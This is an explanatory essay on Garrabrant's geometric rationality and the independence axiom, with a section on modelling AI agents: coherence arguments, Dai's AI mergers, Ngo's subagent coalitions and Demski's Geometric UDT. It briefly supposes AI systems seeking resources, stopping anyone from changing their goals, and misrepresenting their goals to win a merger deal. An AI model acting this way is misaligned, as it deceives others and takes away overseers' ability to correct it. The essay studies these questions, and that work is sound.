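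Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to describe outcomes that finely or to give up the axiom. The fine description makes the VNM theorem hard to apply, because the theorem requires preferences over all lotteries, including those that yield a given outcome for certain. Nobody can be certain in advance of getting "Atlanta after missing an 80 percent chance of California". Also, if we may always add another detail to the outcomes, no pattern of choices can violate independence.

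### Paying Alice instead

Another objection is that Alice and Bob have overlooked a better deal. Suppose living in Atlanta instead of Boston is worth $50,000 to Alice and costs Bob the equivalent of $60,000. If the job falls through, they could go to Boston, with Bob paying Alice $55,000, and each would be $5,000 better off than in Atlanta. The chance of California might then affect how much Bob pays, but no longer where they live if the job falls through.

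*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* illustrates the general point with a pile of tokens that Bob can exchange for far more money than Alice can. Splitting the tokens wastes money, because Bob could exchange them all and give Alice a share of the proceeds. When both parties value money linearly and have enough of it to make any side payment needed, Nash bargaining picks the option with the greatest total value in money and splits the gain equally. The choice of city then satisfies independence, because it depends only on the sum of the two parties' values.

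Garrabrant accepts this objection. He says that if the couple can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum at that rate and compensate each other. He used the choice of a lifelong home as his example because compensation might not be possible for such a large decision. Even a couple with enough savings may not value money linearly over amounts that large. So the objection limits how often a group should violate independence, but doesn't rule it out.

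### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's coin

A more theoretical objection relies on a result from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), which derived social welfare as a weighted sum of individual utilities. Epstein and Segal (1992) explain in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* that Harsanyi assumed that every individual obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The last assumption means that society's expected utility can depend only on its members' expected utilities. Since all of these are linear in the probabilities, society's expected utility must be a sum of its members' with fixed weights.

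One critic of Garrabrant concluded that only a weighted sum can count as a group's preferences. On this view, Nash bargaining may be a useful way to settle disputes, but calling it a form of rationality confuses people. Garrabrant asked why Bob can have preferences if the couple cannot. He thinks a single person may reasonably treat different kinds of preferences the way the couple treats Alice and Bob.

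The theorem can't settle the dispute over independence, because Harsanyi assumes independence for society. The economist Peter Diamond challenged that assumption in 1967 with a case like that of the two people and the prize, in which a government must give an indivisible good to one of two identical citizens. Under independence, tossing a coin is exactly as good as giving it to the first citizen, but many people would prefer the toss because it gives both a fair chance. Epstein and Segal quote a judge who took a similar view in the case of a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot.

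Harsanyi replied in 1975 that artificial lotteries are superfluous, because people's circumstances already come from "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Another objection is that if one coin toss is good, a second must be too, so nobody ever gets the prize. Epstein and Segal answer both points by saying that society should randomize only between options it considers equally good. Once a coin, or nature, has favored one person, the claims are no longer equal. In their model, anyone who would have been favored by the other result then gets less weight, as Bob does after losing the job.

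Epstein and Segal replace independence with two other conditions, which apply when society is indifferent between two lotteries. First, society must also be indifferent between mixing them with probabilities one-third and two-thirds and mixing them with those probabilities swapped, and likewise for other proportions. Second, if its members disagree about which lottery is better, society must strictly prefer an even mixture to either one. Together with continuity and respect for unanimous preferences, these conditions imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of individual utilities.

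The product of two utilities is quadratic, so the case of Alice and Bob satisfies both conditions, but the product of three utilities is not quadratic. For example, utilities of (4, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) both have a product of 4, but a mixture with one third of the first has a product of about 5.56, and a mixture with two thirds of it has a product of about 5.33. Epstein and Segal's argument for valuing fair chances therefore doesn't lead to Garrabrant's rule when there are more than two parties.

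Other principles are at stake besides independence. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) extends Harsanyi's theorem without assuming expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that preferring Diamond's coin toss violates even state dominance, the widely accepted principle that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the uncertainty resolves. Whichever way the coin lands, one citizen has the good and the other doesn't, which is no better than giving it to one of them without a toss. Anyone who prefers the toss must also reject state dominance, or count the fair chance as part of the outcome.

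### A series of choices

With equal weights, Garrabrant's rule is a version of what moral philosophers call ex-ante prioritarianism. This view applies a function that rises ever more slowly, such as the logarithm, to each person's expected well-being, and then adds up the results. One attraction is that it never recommends an option if another gives everyone higher expected well-being, though this guarantee covers only single choices.

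Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and then someone must choose how well off Alice and Bob will be. One option gives each of them 10. The other gives Alice 17 and Bob 5 if the coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. After either result, the product of their two amounts is 100 under the equal option and 85 under the unequal one, so someone who applies the rule after the toss will always choose the equal option. Before the toss, however, always choosing the unequal option would have given each of them an expected 11.

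An updateless agent avoids the problem by keeping to the plan that scored higher before the toss, which is the unequal one, by 121 to 100. If the coin lands heads, the agent knowingly leaves Bob with 5 when he could have had 10. That is awkward for prioritarians, who want to help whoever is worse off. Garrabrant can accept it more easily, because his kind of fairness also counts the world where the coin landed tails. But a utilitarian would choose the same plan, since its total is 22 rather than 20. When everyone has the same chance of being lucky, committing to the geometric rule in advance can protect the person who turns out to be unlucky no better than adding utilities does.

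The agent also needs a time from which to judge its policies. Suppose the chance of California was only 10 percent before Bob's interview. If Alice and Bob had chosen a single fallback city then, they would have chosen Boston. After the interview, with the chance at 80 percent, they would choose Atlanta. Epstein and Segal leave the starting time open, and Garrabrant doesn't specify one either.

Starting from each agent's first choice doesn't solve the problem. If Alice's first choice comes after heads and Bob's after tails, each will choose 10 for both of them, and they again lose the higher expectation. Starting from the beginning of time would give everyone the same starting point. But some people might never have been born, and it is unclear what well-being to assign them in the histories where they don't exist. Without that value, they have no expected utility for the rule to multiply.

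## What it implies for modelling AI agents

Much of the theory of AI risk assumes that an advanced AI will act as if it were maximizing a single utility function. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives the VNM theorem as one reason to expect this. The reasoning, known as a coherence argument, is that an agent that violates the axioms can lose money to a Dutch book, so a capable agent, or whoever trains it, will remove the violations. The resulting agent has one fixed goal, and for most goals, gaining resources and stopping anyone from changing the goal will help the agent succeed.

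If a rational agent may violate independence, this argument fails, because the other three axioms do not imply expected utility maximization. An AI could still turn out to be a maximizer for other reasons. *Math for AI safety* points out that reinforcement learning, the dominant way to train AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward and so builds in an objective. A geometrically rational AI would not necessarily be safe either, because it is fair to the parties whose utilities it multiplies together, and these may not include humans.

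Some researchers think VNM is still the best available model of rational agents. One of them compared it to Newton's theory of gravity, whose predictions people still use despite its known flaws. Critics replied that physicists know where Newton's theory breaks down, whereas people, animals, companies and language models depart from expected utility all the time, and no simple rule predicts when. VNM also assumes unlimited computing power, which *Math for AI safety* calls a serious drawback.

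The same disagreement appears in the comments on Anna Salamon's essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*. One commenter says the real test is whether anyone can Dutch-book the agent, which can be checked even if the agent has no explicit utility function or doesn't know what it wants. Another answers that a Dutch book only matters to an agent that cares solely about outcomes. An agent that also cares about how it acts can admit that it is exploitable and keep acting the same way. We could count its way of acting as part of the outcome, and the theorem would apply again, but we could no longer use it to predict that the agent seeks power.

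### Merging two AIs

Wei Dai doubted that rational AIs must be VNM agents 14 years before Garrabrant's sequence. In *trade or merge?* (July 2008), Dai suggested that AIs that want to cooperate might do better to merge than to trade. They would build a third AI to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, check its design as they built it, and hand over all their assets. They would then no longer need to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts, so a whole society of AIs might merge into one.

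Less than two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described a case where this fails. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other wants the same for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half of the universe each. They therefore have a reason to cooperate.

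Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI could merge, and the merged AI would have a 95 percent chance of success with paperclips and a 94 percent chance with staples. If it gives both goals equal weight, it will always make paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this and will refuse to merge. Slightly more weight on staples would make the goals tie, which would allow the merged AI to toss a coin but give it no reason to. Any later change in the odds would commit it entirely to one side. If it instead maximizes the product of the two AIs' expected utilities, it will toss a fair coin, whatever the odds of success.

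In Dai's other example, two AIs have different beliefs about the combination to a safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination costs $1, which they could otherwise spend on something worth 2. Each is 90 percent sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 from trying its own. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance and expect only 1.35 from a try, so it would spend the dollar on the other option. The AIs would again refuse to merge. They could agree to an AI that judged each one's prospects by that one's own beliefs, but such an AI would not have the single set of beliefs that the standard theory requires.

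When Dai brought up the paperclips and staples again under Garrabrant's post on independence, a commenter proposed a simple solution. Both AIs hand over their power, someone they both trust tosses a coin, and a new AI is built to maximize the winner's utility function. The odds need not be even. An AI that would win a war 30 percent of the time should accept any chance slightly better than that.

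This solution preserves the prediction that the AI that ends up in charge is an ordinary maximizer. But it also implies that the two original AIs, taken together, strictly prefer a coin toss to either of its results, which no expected utility maximizer can do. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) makes "no benefit of randomization" its central axiom and shows that the Nash solution violates it. The axiom constrains nothing if the options already include every lottery between them. So whether the AIs count as violating anything depends on whether we look at them before or after they agree to use a coin.

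A coin toss is also wasteful when a compromise is possible. If each AI's utility were the square root of its share of the universe, tossing a coin for everything would give each an expected utility of 0.5, whereas an even split would give each about 0.71. An ordinary agent that maximizes the sum of their utilities would choose the split. The paperclip case is hard because a half share is worth nothing to either AI.

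### Agents as coalitions

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, applies bargaining within a single agent. He proposes thinking of intelligent agents as coalitions of subagents that compete and cooperate, each a fairly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals. In an early sketch, he assumed that subagents understand their situation, that bargaining between them affects how the agent's goals develop, and that they can make binding agreements.

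Ngo admitted that each assumption is open to doubt. Training may change a neural network's goals whether or not any part of it consents, and nobody outside the agent enforces promises between its parts. Later versions may be under great pressure to break a promise that an earlier version made when it knew less. Ngo's tentative answer is that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can't expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now.

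Ngo credits Garrabrant with persuading him that the result of bargaining need not satisfy the VNM axioms. He also takes from Garrabrant the idea that agents able to rewrite themselves tend to become updateless, which Ngo reads as advice to respect one's past selves. If this is right, an AI's goals need not collapse into one simple goal as it gets smarter. A less sophisticated subagent could keep influence it secured early on. Ngo hopes that AIs might treat humans in a similar way, since they would give up little by doing so, but he warns against wishful thinking.

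In 2025, Garrabrant argued that merging agents into one expected utility maximizer is too inflexible. Suppose two agents each want as much cake as possible, and twice as much cake is exactly twice as good. A maximizer of a weighted sum of their utilities either gives all the cake to one of them or is indifferent to who gets it. If it is indifferent, a tiny incentive can make it give the whole cake to either agent. If the agents toss a coin instead, the loser has reason to back out. Either agent can also lie about what it wants so that the merged agent favors it.

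Ngo proposes that the agents agree on a procedure that rewards honesty, such as one agent cutting the cake and the other choosing a piece. A procedure also works for decisions that nobody foresaw during the bargaining. For a single mind, he suggests prediction markets to combine the subagents' beliefs, auctions to pick plans, and voting to settle values. He does not derive these mechanisms from Garrabrant's formula, and he says the theory still needs much more mathematics.

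Some of Ngo's readers thought the cake example was unfair to the standard theory. One pointed out that agents who value cake in this way would be glad to risk getting none. Suppose two agents each have half of a budget, which buys 10 cakes of the agent's favorite kind, or 11 if that kind is cheap. Exactly one of the two kinds is cheap, and each is equally likely to be. An agent on its own expects 10.5 cakes. If the agents pool the budget and spend it all on the cheap kind, each gets 22 cakes half the time and none otherwise, or 11 on average. The indifferent maximizer that Ngo rejected would do this. Ngo replied that such deals quickly fail when the bargaining is less than ideal.

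Another reader argued that two AIs would never settle for a merger if a different one were better for both, and that every merger meeting this condition maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. On this view, a coin flip is needed only when several options tie. Ngo replied that the best merger may be unachievable. A married couple might act more consistently if one spouse made every decision and took the other's wishes into account, but the other would be unwise to trust such an arrangement. Both may prefer to keep some power, even if their decisions then sometimes clash.

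AIs might solve the problem of trust by jointly supervising the building of their successor, as Dai's original proposal requires. Ngo thinks this works only if their goals are written explicitly in their code, because two neural networks that nobody can interpret have no utility functions to read off and combine. An AI might also make its own goals harder to satisfy before the merger, to get a better deal.

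Another objection is that a coalition is unstable, because its members could pick a leader at random and become an ordinary maximizer. Ngo thinks they would usually lose too much by doing this. He accepts that coalitions and ideal maximizers become alike as planning approaches perfection, but he expects coalitions to be the better model even of agents well beyond human ability. So the dispute is partly about how close to ideal an AI must be before the theory of ideal maximizers describes it.

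Salamon offers economies as a possible example of something that gains power without being a VNM agent, and credits the idea to Garrabrant. Suppose one trader has $120 and wants a bridge, another has $100 and wants a theater, and the higher bidder decides what gets built. The economy builds the bridge. If there is a chance of a flood, the first trader may spend $40 on insurance. If no flood comes, the economy then builds the theater, because the first trader has only $80 left. The chance of a flood has changed what the economy builds when there is no flood, just as the chance of California changed the couple's choice of city.

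*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* calls economies only a "maybe-example", because Salamon knows of no mathematics that explains how an economy protects itself from armies, thieves and people who would corrupt its institutions. She also knows of none that explains how a VNM agent keeps its own parts in line. She guesses that several kinds of mind could each be stable for a time, and that people and language models may become more like whichever kind they model themselves on. She warns that the alternatives to VNM agents might also kill us if they became powerful enough.

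### Bargaining over what humans value

The independence axiom also matters for how an AI represents the people it is supposed to help. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the axiom is too strong to capture human preferences, and that an AI should infer from data whether those preferences satisfy it.

Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* uses Nash bargaining for an AI that doesn't yet know what humans value. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which Dai devised. Suppose humans value either rainbows or puppies, with even odds. If they value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100, and if they value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90. The wrong choice is worth nothing. The AI will find out which is true within seconds of being switched on.

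The expected utility is 50 for always making rainbows, 45 for always making puppies, and 95 for making whichever turns out to be right. An updateless AI therefore does what we would want and acts on what it learns.

This changes if each hypothesis also assigns value to what happens in the other world. Under the rainbow hypothesis, rainbows in both worlds are worth 200, so the expected utility of always making rainbows is now 100. The expected utility of learning the true values is still only 95, because rainbows and puppies are each made in only one of the two worlds. The AI therefore makes rainbows even after it discovers that humans love puppies.

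Demski's solution is to let the hypotheses bargain, starting from what they would get from an AI that does update. Those starting points are 100 for the rainbow hypothesis and 90 for the puppy hypothesis, and neither may end up with less. The AI therefore can't choose to always make rainbows, because that would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing.

In this example, any gain for one hypothesis is a loss for the other, so they have nothing to trade. Under the rule, learning scores no better than the reverse policy of making puppies where humans value rainbows and rainbows where they value puppies, because both policies give the hypotheses 100 and 90. Now suppose that rainbows in puppy-world were worth 150 to the rainbow hypothesis, and puppies in rainbow-world were worth 120 to the puppy hypothesis. The reverse policy would then give them gains of 50 and 30, and no other policy has a higher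 product. In either world, the AI would make the thing people there don't value. They would have reason to accept this only if they really cared as much about a world that may not exist as about their own.

Demski describes the proposal as VNM-rational, unlike Garrabrant's. The chosen policy can't be improved for one hypothesis without making it worse for the other, and any such policy maximizes expected utility for some prior. In the original example, that prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19 instead of 1/2. Learning then ties with always making rainbows, at an expected utility of about 94.7, so the AI may learn but has no reason to prefer learning. The right prior depends on which policies are available, as do the weights that make the couple look like an ordinary maximizer.

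One commenter objected that if we care equally about both worlds under either hypothesis, the AI should make only rainbows, since they take fewer resources. Demski agrees if the even odds describe a real mixture of preferences. If they describe our uncertainty about what we truly value, he thinks we should want a guarantee that our true values, whatever they are, will be satisfied reasonably well. Another commenter suggested avoiding the problem by giving the AI preferences only about its own world.

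The proposal still fails when hypotheses are exact opposites, and Demski expects machine learning to produce many such pairs. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, any change that benefits some hypotheses harms others, so bargaining cannot begin. He suggests looking for a policy that is best for a large enough coalition of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes the true one, but he does not say how to form the coalition.

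### More than two parties

The December 2025 explainer tried to build a working agent from Garrabrant's ideas and ran into further problems. With two parties, the fallback if they don't agree is what each can get alone. With three, two may prefer to work together without the third, so the fallback depends on which factions would form. The explainer assumes that if anyone refuses a deal, everyone works alone. It leaves open what happens if the parties make threats or meet repeatedly.

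It also found that bargaining between groups can give a different result from bargaining between all their members. Suppose each group's score is the product of its members' gains, and that without a deal the first group would score 4 and the second 1. One joint plan gives them 8 and 3, and another gives them 5 and 5. If all the members bargain together, the second plan wins, by 5 × 5 = 25 to 8 × 3 = 24. If the two groups bargain as units, each counts only its gain over its no-deal score, and the first plan wins, by 4 × 2 = 8 to 1 × 4 = 4. This is a problem for anyone who hopes, as Ngo does, for one theory that covers subagents, people and countries.

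The explainer then discusses whether the smallest parties could be simpler than expected utility maximizers. One candidate is a party that just wants more of one thing, which works for dollars or bananas but not for a thermostat. To hold a person's temperature at 98.6 degrees Fahrenheit, one party's score could be the temperature T and another's 197.2 − T, since the product of the two peaks at 98.6. But above 197.2 degrees the second score is negative, so that party would refuse to cooperate. Nobody's body gets that hot, but a general theory should not depend on the temperature staying below that limit.

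### Tests on AI systems

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether an AI system follows Garrabrant's rule. The closest formal work is *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025), which treats a neural network as a group of subagents. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to it. The paper uses this measure because language models are trained to maximise the logarithm of the probability they assign to the text.

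Lee and colleagues compare two ways of combining subagents. Linear pooling takes the arithmetic average of their probabilities, which amounts to picking one subagent at random to decide. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric average and rescales it so that the probabilities add to 1. A subagent benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution. They prove that linear pooling can never benefit some subagents without harming others. Logarithmic pooling can benefit all of them, but only if there are at least three outcomes.

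For example, suppose two subagents each give a compromise a probability of 90 percent, their own favorite 9 percent and the other's favorite 1 percent. Logarithmic pooling raises the compromise to 93.75 percent and gives each favorite 3.125 percent. Each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.358 to −0.318. Linear pooling lowers it to −0.445.

The result supports Ngo's view that picking a leader at random can be a poor way to share control. It doesn't refute the coin toss for Dai's AIs, because their alternative was war, not full control. It also doesn't bear on independence, because a sum of log probabilities is an ordinary weighted sum of utilities. Lee and colleagues also apply their model to personas in language models. They prove that encouraging a benevolent persona can strengthen a hostile counterpart, and that drawing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment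 more than reinforcing the benevolent one alone.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether several families of language models satisfy the four VNM axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied them more often than models that didn't, and by default they maximized expected gains. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes similar results from other work, along with demonstrations that researchers can take money from language models through Dutch books. The improvement with reasoning fits the prediction that better reasoning brings agents closer to maximizing expected utility. But a geometrically rational agent with only one party to consider also maximizes expected utility, so researchers can't distinguish the two theories using gambles for a single party.

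Even a seemingly clear violation of independence can be hard to interpret. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that an agent may make Allais's choices because it can't compare some of the options, without violating independence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models largely satisfied the axioms it tested but did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition is different from the independence axiom and concerns whether adding an option changes the choice between the others.

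A direct test would have a model choose on behalf of two parties who want different things, as Alice and Bob do. The experimenter would vary the chance that one of them gets a windfall and see whether this reverses the model's choice of what happens if the windfall doesn't come. The experimenter would then tell the model that the windfall had not come and offer to let it switch back for a small fee.
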